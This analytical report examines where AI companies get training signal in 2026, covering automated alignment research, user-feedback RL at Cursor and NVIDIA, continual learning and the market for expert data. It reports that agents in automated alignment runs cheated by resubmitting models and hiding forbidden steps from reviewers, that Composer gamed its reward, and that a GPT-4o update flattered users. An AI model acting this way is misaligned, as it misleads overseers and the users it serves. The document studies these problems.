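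In the study's final and more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet used about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on an AI-run safety audit, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Meta's Llama 2-Chat had needed over 1.4 million human comparisons. The early version of Opus had already had some safety training, and Sonnet was optimising for the same audit that measured its success, so the true saving is smaller than these numbers suggest, though it still looks large.

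A monitoring system caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 methods. Most of these cases were agents resubmitting the same model in the hope of getting a higher score by chance, but some tried to hide forbidden steps from the reviewer. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from researchers at Arcadia Impact, reports that agents often misunderstood the intent of a task when they had a metric to raise, and that people who read the logs misunderstood what had happened. Human oversight of this work may therefore take more time than the low rate of cheating suggests.

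Both this study and TASTE deal with AI safety research, so the subject can't explain why their results differ. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested a skill between the two. Models designed a series of experiments on a fixed research problem, and a separate coding agent carried them out. Claude Opus 5.5 reached the best human expert's score with 2.3 times less computing power (the 95% range is 1.15 to 4.37). AI already seems able to show good research judgement when the problem is settled and the results are numerical. TasteVal didn't test choosing the problem, and frmsaul (2026) argues in *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* that people still have to decide which metrics are worth raising.

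### Whether the skill carries over

If practice on checkable tasks builds general ability, results on other tasks should improve too, even if they start lower. Some of these results have improved. In the Center for AI Safety's test of freelance jobs, the best agents' share of passable work rose from 2.5% to about 20% in a year, IT Brew reports. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents' success rate on internal research tasks lasting two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) also reports progress on tasks that are hard to score.

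However, AI still handles much longer tasks in checkable tests than in real work. Kinniment's team at METR finds that the best public models complete half of the checkable tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours. OpenAI's agents complete just under half of real tasks that take two to four hours, roughly a tenth as long. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* uses company data of this kind to argue that benchmarks greatly overstate what AI can do at work. The two measurements cover different models and define success differently, so the factor of ten is rough, but the gap is too large to dismiss. The results for OpenAI's agents also varied widely by type of task. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users.

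Results are worse when the work depends mostly on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that six models were given real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

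AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes an experiment in which researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars and six days. The original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. They found some of the agents' early ideas impressive, but the agents had dropped these after trying them on poor data. The AI judge was fairly good in these cases, as the agents' own reviews picked up many of the faults that the experts later found. However, the agents responded by adding caveats instead of changing their approach. Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work.

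*IdeaTaste* (2026) had six models write proposals from the literature available in 2025, then compared the proposals with what whole research communities published in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did far worse on the specific approaches. The test partly measures conformity, because a good idea that everyone else had missed would count against a model.

None of this isolates the effect of training on checkable tasks. AI companies also buy expert demonstrations of office work, which could explain the better freelance results even if gains on checkable tasks don't carry over to other work. The evidence that gains don't carry over automatically is a little stronger. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress mainly in programming and mathematics, where RL can use verifiers, and warns that it may not extend to other tasks. On TASTE, every model except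 Fable 5 scored close to chance, even though the models were released over most of a year in which AI improved enormously at programming and mathematics.

An AI laboratory may not need experts' opinions of a research proposal, because it can run the experiment and see whether the model improves. This check is slow and expensive, and it makes the laboratory depend on computing power instead of human feedback. It doesn't work when nobody can recognise a good result. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing but badly mistaken evidence that a dangerous model is safe, even if they aren't trying to deceive anyone. More human feedback on such work would help only if the people giving it could spot the mistakes.

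## What deployed products have learned from their users

Experts who rate a research proposal have to guess how the research would turn out. People who use an AI product often find out for themselves. Their code runs or it doesn't, and they keep it or delete it. A company can record this behaviour and train on it without hiring raters:

1. The company releases a version of the model.
2. Its software records what users do with each answer, such as accepting it, editing it, complaining or asking again.
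3. The company converts this behaviour into a numerical reward.
4. RL adjusts the model towards answers that earned more.
5. Automatic tests, and sometimes people, check the new version for faults.
6. The company releases the new version, often to a small share of users first, and the loop starts again.

Most developers release a new version every few months, so each round of this loop takes them months. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has cut that to a few hours.

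### Cursor's autocomplete and coding agent

Cursor's Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept by pressing the Tab key. It handles more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If *p* is the chance that the programmer accepts, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

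0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Showing a suggestion is therefore worthwhile only if the programmer has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. The model learns when to show nothing as well as what to suggest. In 2022, GitHub's rival product, Copilot, used a separate filter to hide suggestions that scored below 15%.

Cursor updates the model using a standard result about RL:

∇*J* = average of [*R* · ∇log π(*a*|*s*)]

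*J* is the average reward, π(*a*|*s*) is the probability that the model makes suggestion *a* in situation *s*, and *R* is the reward it earned. ∇ is the direction in which to change the model's parameters. Each update makes suggestions with a positive reward more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The formula holds only for suggestions made by the current version of the model, so each update also makes the old records slightly out of date, and Cursor has to release the new version to collect fresh ones. Each round of release and collection takes 1.5 to 2 hours, during which Tab handles roughly 25 to 33 million requests.

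The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. They therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all the improvement came from showing fewer unwanted ones. For example, if programmers had accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions from the old model, the new model would have made 79 suggestions in their place, and programmers would have rejected about 49 instead of 70.

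Cursor later applied the method to Composer, an agent that reads files, runs commands and changes code across a whole project. Developers usually train such agents in simulated projects. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that simulating a programmer's computer is much easier than simulating the programmer. Learning from real users avoids the need to simulate the programmer. Each round collects billions of tokens of user interactions and takes about five hours.

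In a live comparison, users kept the updated agent's edits 2.28% more often, sent dissatisfied follow-up messages 3.13% less often, and waited 10.3% less time for a response. Cursor doesn't give the starting levels or the number of rounds behind these improvements, so it isn't clear whether the gains were still growing.

The gains are good evidence that Composer became a better fit for its users, but weak evidence that it became more capable. An agent could achieve them by working faster, following a project's style and asking questions at better moments, without solving any problem it couldn't solve before. The two measures of user behaviour are also probably close to what Cursor rewarded in training. Composer also learned to earn reward in ways that didn't help users, so Cursor had to change the reward rules.

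Composer's users currently respond within about an hour. As agents take on longer tasks, Cursor expects people to check on them every few hours or less often. Feedback will then be scarcer but more informative, because users will judge a finished piece of work. Each round of learning will also take at least as long as the wait for feedback, but even a week would be short compared with the months between generations of models. The delay matters more for slow outcomes, such as whether code is still easy to maintain a year later.

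### Where Composer's larger gains came from

Cursor has relied mostly on other methods to make its models more capable. According to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), Cursor started with Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and continued its pretraining on mostly code. Cursor then trained the model by RL in simulated sessions. The agent's average success rate rose, and so did how often at least one of several attempts succeeded, which suggests that the agent learned to solve new problems as well as becoming more dependable.

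The next version, Composer 2.5, used the same base model and 25 times as many synthetic tasks, according to The Indian Express's *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). In *Composer 2.5*, Cursor attributes the improvement to larger-scale training, more complex RL environments and new learning methods. A company could do all of this without releasing a product.

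Real use still helped Cursor decide what to train its model on. It chose RL tasks to match the most common uses of the product, and it built its own benchmark from real coding sessions. The typical task in this benchmark requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public benchmarks. The typical request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 in public benchmarks. A developer that trained its model only on tasks like those in public benchmarks would therefore prepare it for jobs that are smaller and more fully described than the ones programmers actually request.

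However, the sessions in Cursor's benchmark came from its own engineers, so a laboratory full of programmers could collect similar examples without any customers.

Grok 4.5, which Elon Musk's SpaceXAI released in July 2026, is a better test of whether user data can help a general model. Its training data included trillions of tokens recording how programmers and coding agents work in Cursor, according to *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 Undercuts Anthropic and OpenAI on Coding Agent Pricing*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that SpaceXAI said the model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on several important benchmarks but did not beat competitors' largest and newest models.

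This shows that a strong general model can be trained partly on user data, but not how much that data contributed. The developers also added science problems, research papers and other knowledge work, and they had access to one of the world's largest computing sites. To isolate the effect of the Cursor data, they would have to train the same model without it. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), so it can now easily collect more user data.

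### Three months of complaints at NVIDIA

Few products have as much traffic as Cursor. *Adaptive Data Flywheel* (Shukla, Knowles and colleagues, 2025) describes what NVIDIA learned from an internal assistant that answers employees' questions on topics such as benefits, company policies and the cafeteria menu. More than 30,000 people had access to it, but only about 800 used it in a given week, and together they asked around 2,000 questions a week. At that rate, the assistant would need about 240 years to handle as many requests as Tab does in one round of training.

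Over three months, employees gave 729 thumbs-up and 495 thumbs-down. That is about one rating for every 20 questions. A thumbs-down also doesn't show what went wrong, because the assistant works in several stages. It sends the question to one of seven specialised parts, rewrites it as a search query, retrieves documents and writes an answer. NVIDIA's team looked for errors in the first two stages:

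| Fault | Share of the 495 complaints | Repair | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question sent to the wrong part | 26 cases (5.25%) | Trained a smaller model on 685 examples, split between training and testing | Accuracy stayed at 96%, and the step took 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26 |
| Question badly rewritten | About 16 cases (3.2%) | Trained a smaller model on synthetic examples | Accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5%, and the step took 1.1 seconds instead of 1.9 |
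| Everything else | 453 cases (91.5%) | None reported | None reported |

NVIDIA mainly made the assistant faster and cheaper, by using models with 8 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. The 3.7-point gain in accuracy is less certain. Shukla's team had another model generate 5,000 examples from only four real mistakes and tested the new system on 500 of them, so the gain may be partly chance, and the test questions may not resemble what employees ask.

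A single employee's complaint could still expose a mistake that a model couldn't find by reasoning. For example, the assistant had interpreted "RESS" as a resource planning team, but at NVIDIA it means Real Estate and Site Services. Finding such complaints took a lot of labour, though. An AI judge flagged 140 questions as sent to the wrong part of the assistant, but only 32 had been. People also had to read 250 complaints to find about ten badly rewritten questions.

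### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

User feedback can also make a model worse. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an early assessment of the cause. The company had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users, who sometimes favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. OpenAI doesn't say how much the new reward contributed on its own.

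The update also passed most of OpenAI's checks. None of the automatic tests used to approve a release measured flattery. A small group of users tried the model and liked it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reaction. The user test was unlikely to expose the problem because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that OpenAI had just added to the training. Cursor's live comparisons have a similar weakness, although flattery is less likely to persuade users to keep broken code.

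After the model was released to everyone, the same users whose ratings had probably contributed to the fault helped reveal it quickly. OpenAI watched how people used the model for two days, changed its system prompt on the Sunday night and began restoring the old version the next day.

In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should be a better target, but it takes longer to measure. A company that wants to know whether people are still glad of some advice a month later has to wait at least a month in each round of training. Human testing also limits how short a round can be. Cursor can run automatic tests within its five-hour round, but expert testers would have little time to get to know each version.

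### How quickly extra user data loses value

Cursor, NVIDIA and OpenAI describe what happened when they used feedback, but not how doubling it would change the results. Economists have studied this question for search engines, which learn from users' clicks.

Klein, Kurmangaliyeva and colleagues ran an experiment with Cliqz, a small German search engine, for *How Important Are User-Generated Data for Search Result Quality?* (2025). Cliqz kept its algorithm fixed and produced results using different fractions of its data on past searches, from 0.1% to 100%. People then rated a sample of the results without knowing which system or how much data had produced them.

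Search quality stopped improving at about 20% of Cliqz's data for popular searches, while for rare searches it was still rising at 100%. Rare searches came up only about once a week each but together made up 74% of traffic. Cliqz's results were about as good as Google's for popular searches but much worse for rare ones. The experiment can't show whether more data would have closed that gap, because Google also has a different algorithm and its own index of the web.

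Large search engines seem to gain less from extra data than small ones do. In *Sources of Market Power in Web Search*, Allcott, Castillo and colleagues (2026) used internal records from Microsoft's search engine, Bing, to estimate how often people click on its results as it collects more data. They found a logarithmic relationship, so each doubling of the data raises the click-through rate by about the same amount. They predict that access to Google's data would raise Bing's rate from 23.5% to 24.8%.

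Google has about eight times Bing's share of the American desktop searches that Allcott's team studied. If Google also has eight times as much data, its lead amounts to three doublings, each worth about 0.4 percentage points. The team considers this part of its work more speculative than the rest. A field experiment in China that Klein and colleagues cite found a similarly modest effect. When a smaller search engine lost access to the market leader's suggestions, clicks on its own suggestions fell by 4.6%.

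Language models may need less user data than search engines. A click on one search result does little to improve unrelated searches, while a language model can apply a correction to many differently worded requests. But a programmer's session contains far more information than a click, so additional sessions may remain useful for longer. The findings from search engines are therefore better evidence for the general pattern, in which gains level off early on common requests and continue on rare ones, than for how much data an AI company needs.

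### Which conversations companies can train on

AI companies can't train on everything their users do. As the first section described, OpenAI may train on interactions with ChatGPT and Codex, subject to privacy settings and opt-outs. Anthropic used to train on consumers' conversations only if they opted in. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) reports that from September 2025 consumers had to opt out to prevent this, and that the opt-out has exceptions.

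Anthropic's *Updates to our consumer terms* says the company keeps new or resumed chats and coding sessions for up to five years if the user allows training, and for 30 days if not. The company doesn't use deleted conversations for future training. The change to the default privacy setting probably matters more than the retention period. Allcott and colleagues estimate that 34% of search users persistently pay no attention to which search engine they use, and many people are likely to leave a privacy setting alone too.

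Separate terms cover business customers. The July changes described in Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* (2026) apply to the Free, Pro and Max plans, but not to the Team and Enterprise plans or the developer platform. This limits the range of data as well as the amount, because consumer chats probably include few complete records of how an insurer settles a claim or a hospital plans its staffing.

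### Continual learning at the end of 2026

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* describes how AI companies keep training and deployment separate, so a model doesn't learn while people are talking to it. This is true even of Cursor's models, although they stay fixed for only hours at a time.

Continual learning would remove the separation, but it faces an old problem, catastrophic forgetting. A neural network stores what it learns across the same parameters, so training on something new can overwrite earlier learning. Transformer describes several ways around this. Developers can mix old training material with the new. They can also leave the main model unchanged and train a small set of extra parameters, which works for minor adjustments but not for a large new skill. Or they can store notes outside the model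 and put them back into its context when they are needed.

Google's Nested Learning approach changes the design of the model itself, so that some parts of the network update quickly to absorb new information while others update slowly to preserve what was learned earlier. The test model had at most 1.3 billion parameters and did better than standard transformers on several benchmarks. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, thought the approach probably just made the model forget a little less. He noted that people still have to prepare the model's training data, whereas a person can work out from ordinary experience what there is to learn.

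Existing methods also have different weaknesses. Systems that rewrite their own prompts adapt quickly to a new task but can do worse on later ones. Online RL handles changing facts better but is sensitive to noisy rewards, a serious drawback when the reward comes from users. The LessWrong essay *Are we in a continual learning overhang?* is more optimistic, arguing that general AI could arrive sooner than people expect if recent techniques work at larger scale and no other major obstacle appears.

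Sholto Douglas of Anthropic predicted a satisfying solution to continual learning in 2026, but in August Patel still treated it as being in the future in *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*. Patel compares present methods to teaching the saxophone through a line of beginners, each of whom plays once and leaves written notes for the next. However good the notes become, no student will play well on the first attempt. The comparison fits skills that need practice better than facts about a workplace, which a model can often use as soon as it reads them.

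### Earlier releases, growing leads and lock-in

Patel expects continual learning to lead AI companies to release their best models sooner. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 but didn't release it until June. If models learned mainly from deployment, a competitor with a weaker model could use those four months to catch up. Mythos could still have learned from Anthropic's staff during that time, but from a much narrower range of work.

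He also predicts that the best model's lead will grow. It will attract more users with harder work, and their feedback will improve it, which will attract still more users. This is a change of emphasis from his December 2025 essay, where he noted that earlier supposed advantages of this kind, including engagement with chatbots, had done little to reduce competition. He expected rivals to copy the first partial successes in continual learning, and thought reaching human level might take another five to ten years.

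For leads to grow in this way, more use has to improve the product substantially, and a better product has to attract many more users. Both effects look weak in web search. Allcott's team estimated that Bing would gain little from having Google's data. To test whether quality affects how many people use a search engine, the team paid some Google users to try Bing and reversed the order of its results for part of that group. People noticed the lower quality, but Bing's share fell by only 3.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 2.9, so the true effect could be zero. This evidence weakens Patel's prediction but doesn't refute it, because businesses that buy AI to do expensive work will probably respond more strongly to quality than people using a free search engine.

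Customers seem more likely to become locked in to one supplier. Today, a programmer can start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's. Patel argues that once a model has learned a business over several months, switching suppliers will be like dismissing an experienced employee and training a new one. AI companies could then charge more. He expects businesses to resist, and AI companies to respond by subsidising customers who allow training on their sessions or by withholding the best models from those who refuse.

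The strength of the lock-in depends on where the model stores what it learns. A business can give its documents and notes to another supplier, but changes to a model's parameters are harder to transfer. Separate parameters are also expensive to run. By Patel's rough calculation, a model like DeepSeek V3 uses its chips efficiently only when it generates more than 2,400 responses at once. A large company might have that much traffic, but a single user with their own version could need over 100 times as much computing power per response.

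Lock-in also doesn't require the AI company's general model to improve, because the company could keep a separate version for each customer and never combine what those versions learn. To widen its lead, the company would have to combine what they learn, which Patel thinks may be technically harder. Customers also have more reason to refuse this, because it would benefit their competitors.

Even pooled learning may bring diminishing returns. Patel himself has pointed out that the millionth AI consultant may see little that the others have missed. Extra copies seem mainly to save time. If a situation comes up once in 10,000 days of work, a thousand copies would meet it about every ten days, so a million would add little. If it comes up once in 10 million days, a thousand copies would meet it about every 27 years, and a million about every ten days.

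A very large deployment is therefore more valuable when such rare situations make up more of the job. In search, most traffic comes from queries that are individually rare, which favours companies with many users. But a model that could handle an unfamiliar case by reasoning from similar ones wouldn't need to encounter every case first, so better sample efficiency would reduce the advantage of deploying a million copies.

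## What AI companies pay for human expertise and workplace records

Users show an AI company which answers they keep and which they reject, but few write out how to do a job from start to finish or draw up a marking scheme for it. AI companies pay other people to do that. These purchases are useful evidence of what the companies can't yet make themselves, or can't make as cheaply.

### From an expert's hour to a training signal

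AI companies buy demonstrations, RL environments and rubrics. A rubric lists what a good answer should contain, so that an AI judge can score work with no single right answer.

OpenAI has reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations, in an effort called Project Mercury, according to Forethought. Combining the accounts of several suppliers gives a plausible route for a task of this kind:

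1. A supplier recruits a banker. At Mercor, one of the largest suppliers, an AI system conducts the first interview and new recruits install time-tracking software.
2. The banker sets a task, such as valuing a company from its accounts, and records each step of the solution.
3. The banker writes the marking scheme. It might give three points out of ten for a balance sheet that balances and two for realistic growth assumptions.
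4. AI systems do much of the checking, as Reuters' *Snorkel AI valued at $3.5 billion amid surging demand* describes at another supplier.
5. The AI company trains a model on the demonstration, then has it attempt the task many times in a copy of a spreadsheet program. An attempt that scores seven points out of ten might earn a reward of 0.7.

Pay varies widely. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* describes a video editor who earns up to $45 an hour for writing captions and rating AI-generated clips. Poets can earn up to $150 an hour and dermatologists up to $250. Mercor tracks its contractors partly to stop them from using AI to judge AI, and it has caught some doing so. For humanoid robots, *AI 시대 가장 비싼 데이터는 무엇인가* (Lee, 2026) gives a supplier's estimate of $80 to $150 per hour of recorded movement.

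The cost of a whole task is harder to estimate, but Mechanize's figure of about one engineer-week per RL environment gives a rough idea. Forty hours at $150 an hour comes to $6,000, and a supplier that pays two thirds of its revenue to its workers would charge $9,000. If the model makes 1,000 attempts, the human work costs $9 per attempt. That is good value until the model masters the task and the company has to buy a harder one.

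### What the suppliers earn

The most detailed figures are for Mercor. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarises a report by The Information on one of the company's financial documents. Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, about 91% of it from AI model developers. Its annualised revenue (one month's revenue multiplied by twelve) reached $2 billion in June. That month therefore brought in about $167 million, compared with a monthly average of $102 million for the half-year. Customers have not yet paid Mercor $2 billion in any single year.

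Mercor pays about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, or roughly $410 million for the half-year. At $100 an hour, that is 4.1 million hours of work, or about 4,000 people working full-time. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, writes in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that the company's network includes more than five million experts. Shared among five million people, $410 million is about $80 each, so most of them must have done very little paid work in that time.

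| Supplier | Latest reported figure | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mercor | $2 billion annualised, June 2026 | 茄子 |
| Handshake | More than $1 billion annualised, early 2026 | Inc. Russia |
| Micro1 | $500 million annualised, up from $100 million eight months earlier | Inc. Russia |
| Snorkel AI | More than $350 million annualised, up from about $20 million a year earlier | Reuters |
| Scale AI | Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the company in June 2025 | Reuters |

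Inc. Russia's figures come from TechCrunch. They are gross, and Micro1 keeps only $150 million to $200 million of its $500 million.

The first four suppliers have combined annualised revenue of about $3.9 billion. That total excludes Scale and Surge AI, which specialises in human feedback and experts' preferences, so the whole market is larger. But some of the four suppliers' customers are banks and government agencies, not AI developers.

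Investors expect the demand to last. They value Mercor at $20 billion and Snorkel at $3.5 billion, each about ten times annualised revenue. Osawa's *Why China's Answer to Surge AI Got a $1 Billion Valuation* describes a Chinese supplier valued at $1 billion with only $30 million in orders. But Mercor forecasts that AI developers' share of its revenue will fall below a third by 2030 as it sells more to start-ups and large companies in other industries.

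AI developers don't depend much on any one supplier. Meta stopped working with Mercor after a security breach in March 2026 and had not resumed by July. It could turn to other suppliers, including Scale, which it partly owns.

### Data's share of the budget

AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on outside data and tens of billions on compute, according to Transformer. Anthropic's share prospectus shows revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. Hindustan Times reports that it spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure and $3.2 billion on sales, marketing and partners. If those categories don't overlap, they leave about $4.8 billion for everything else, including outside data.

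Anthropic therefore can't have spent much more than half as much on human data as on compute. It probably spent far less, because the $4.8 billion also covers the salaries and shares of several thousand employees. A similar calculation for 2025, using Reuters figures, leaves $5.3 billion for everything except compute and infrastructure.

AI companies also use their own chips to produce data. Transformer mentions guesses that this takes around 20% of their compute. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. A fifth of that is close to $8 billion. If the guess applies only to compute for research and development, the figure is still more than $5 billion, because Downing (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its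 compute goes to R&D*, reports that less than a third of the bill went to serving customers.

If the 20% guess is roughly right, Anthropic alone spends more on generating data with its own computers than all customers combined spend with the four suppliers. It may still need the experts, because much of this computing could consist of attempts at tasks that people wrote. In that case, the two kinds of spending would rise together. Snorkel's chief executive, Alex Ratner, told Reuters that for the foreseeable future all useful training data will involve some human input, and that all of it will also need automated methods. He sells that combination, but his description matches how the work is done today.

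Data can still matter a great deal when it takes a small share of the budget. Suppose progress is proportional to data raised to one exponent times compute raised to another, as in the growth equation with a data term. A company that spent each extra dollar where it helped most would divide its money between data and compute in proportion to the two exponents. If it spent a tenth as much on outside data as on compute, halving the data would slow progress about as much as cutting compute by 7%.

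This suggests that AI companies could lose a substantial part of their human data without much harm. But the calculation assumes they can buy as much good data as they want at current prices. If they can't, they spend less on it than it is worth to them, and the 7% is too low. The equation is also unreliable for predicting what would happen with no new human data at all, because nobody has observed a leading developer in that position.

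### Whether money removes the limit

Davidson is optimistic about the supply of expertise and told Transformer that "The market economy will find a way." Revenue at data suppliers would grow quickly whether AI companies were struggling to get enough expertise or simply finding it good value, so prices and the quality of the work are more informative than total spending.

At Mercor, experts are taking a shrinking share of what customers pay, the opposite of what one would expect if experts were scarce in general. The company's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. Mercor expects it to reach 46% next year and 56% by 2030. Part of the change may come from selling products that need less labour. A weak job market also helps the suppliers. Mint describes white-collar workers who have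 applied for hundreds of jobs and now train AI instead.

Some kinds of expert are scarce, though. Peter McIntyre's company, Trajectory Labs, builds RL environments that train models to resist prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. It needs people who are very good at attacking AI systems to write the tasks, and McIntyre told Transformer that only a limited number are available to hire. He also warns that anyone who tries to build environments too quickly will "just produce slop". Transformer adds that experts are scarce in many other fields too.

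Higher pay can attract such people from other work, but it mostly moves the same few experts between AI companies. Training new experts takes much longer than training a model. Such shortages will also become more common as models improve, because a model that already matches an average lawyer can learn little from one. Consistent with this, Ratner says AI developers have moved on from simple labelling to harder and higher-stakes data.

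When suppliers sell the same dataset more than once, several AI companies can learn from scarce expert work that was done only once. Inc. Russia reports that Micro1 sells some ready-made datasets to several customers at a gross margin of 80% to 90%. Critics in the industry object that ready-made datasets from some suppliers help Chinese developers catch up with American ones. Micro1's founder says the company doesn't sell to Chinese model developers.

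AI companies other than the leader can also train on a stronger model's answers. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports Anthropic's estimate that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including AI developers that train on Claude's answers. That is about $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion of its $33 billion in revenue over nine months. Even if only part of that money paid for copying, Claude's answers may be a serious alternative to human experts as a source of training data.

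AI companies have so far spent mainly on data for a limited range of jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* counts 923 American occupations, of which only 208 have a task with at least five questions in the AI benchmarks it examined. These include 29 of 36 computing and mathematics occupations, but only 12 of 89 healthcare practitioner occupations. The map covers tests, not training data, and Mercor profits from filling the gaps. Still, AI companies are unlikely to have bought large amounts of training data for jobs they hardly test.

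The cost of covering the rest depends on how much data AI needs for each job. Davidson's plan to record 1,000 people for four months would produce about 700,000 hours per job. At $100 an hour, that would cost $70 million per job, or about $65 billion for all 923 occupations. This is only about 7% of the $900.9 billion that Anthropic has committed to long-term purchases and leases, mostly for computing. The estimate is probably too high, because many jobs pay less than $100 an hour and the people recorded would be doing their normal work anyway.

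Reed's estimate for a field like coding is at least 10 billion hours, which would cost at least $1 trillion at the same hourly rate and occupy about five million people full-time for a year. The companies could therefore pay for enough recordings if AI learns about as efficiently as people do, but not if it keeps learning as it does now. Even in the cheaper case, AI companies need permission from the employers of the people in the recordings.

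### Why companies keep their records

Foody distinguishes between knowing how people do a task and knowing how a particular company does it, with its own systems, rules and standards. An AI company can hire an accountant to teach a model how accounting is generally done. Knowledge of how a particular company works is in its emails, drafts, support tickets and approvals, and in its employees' heads.

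According to Davidson, companies refuse to share this knowledge because it protects many of them from competitors. If an AI company trains a general model on it, those competitors will soon be using the same model. He notes that the most successful sales pitch for business AI is currently a promise never to train on the customer's data.

The Information reports that Nvidia, Palantir and Booz Allen have restricted their use of Anthropic's products over fears about data. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributes Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter partly to problems with how long it retains data from its Fable model, and notes that the prospectus discusses these problems. Companies that object to an AI developer keeping their data will probably object even more to the developer training on it.

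Davidson thinks a high enough price would persuade reluctant companies to sell their records. AI trained on a company's records could create far more value across the economy than the company could earn alone, so the AI developer could pay more than all of the company's expected future profits, perhaps in shares. He thinks such deals are rare today because AI isn't yet good enough to make the records worth that much.

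His argument depends on how many companies' records the developer needs. Suppose ten insurers each expect future profits worth $1 billion, and an AI that could settle claims would be worth $8 billion to its developer. If one insurer's records are enough, the developer can offer more than $1 billion for them. The insurers may compete to sell, because the nine that don't sell will have to compete with the AI anyway. If the developer needs all ten sets of records, matching the insurers' expected profits would cost $10 billion, which is more than the AI is worth to it.

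The developer can also pay only from what it expects to earn, not from the AI's full value to the economy. If several AI companies offer similar products, competition will pass much of that value to customers. Davidson accepts that some chief executives will refuse because they want to run their own business, and that others will hold out for a better price.

He puts more weight on exclusive deals, in which the AI developer trains a version of its model on one company's records and uses that version only there. Competitors learn nothing from the records, so the company keeps its advantage. But each company's AI learns separately, so one insurer's AI may repeat a mistake that another's has already learned to avoid. The developer's general model doesn't improve either, so such deals would spread AI through the economy without easing a laboratory's shortage of data.

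Companies can also train AI models without going through the leading AI developers. Foody's pitch is that a business can train its own version of a capable open model with Mercor's help, for a fraction of what a leading developer spends. Mercor also works for AI developers, and he says that what it learns from each group helps it serve the other. He may only mean that Mercor's methods improve, but a cautious client would want a contract that limits what Mercor carries over to methods.

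An exclusive deal can still fail. The company has to trust the AI developer to keep its promise, and an outsider would find it hard to tell what a general model had trained on. Employees may refuse to help build their own replacements. Mercor's contractors joke about building theirs, but they applied for the work and get paid extra for it. Laws on customers' data could cause delays, though Davidson doubts they would matter much. Many companies are also slow to adopt anything new.

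In competitive industries, he expects holdouts to give in once one rival has adopted the AI. This argument is persuasive for insurers or retailers, but much less so for hospitals, government offices and utilities, which can refuse for years without losing their customers.

### Deals so far

Lee collects prices from actual transactions. Most come from press reports or estimates, because the parties rarely publish their terms.

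| Data | Deal | Reported price |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reddit posts | Licence to Google, 2024 | $60 million a year |
| Reddit posts | Licence to OpenAI | About $70 million a year |
| News Corp's journalism | Five-year licence to OpenAI | Up to $250 million |
| UK Biobank's genetic data | Nine months of priority access for four drug companies, 2019 | About $120 million |
| 23andMe's genetic data | Sale of the company's assets, 2025 | $305 million |

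Lee also includes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement with authors, the largest payment on the list. It was compensation for piracy, not a purchase. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files, according to Mondaq's *Anthropic's Copyright Settlement*.

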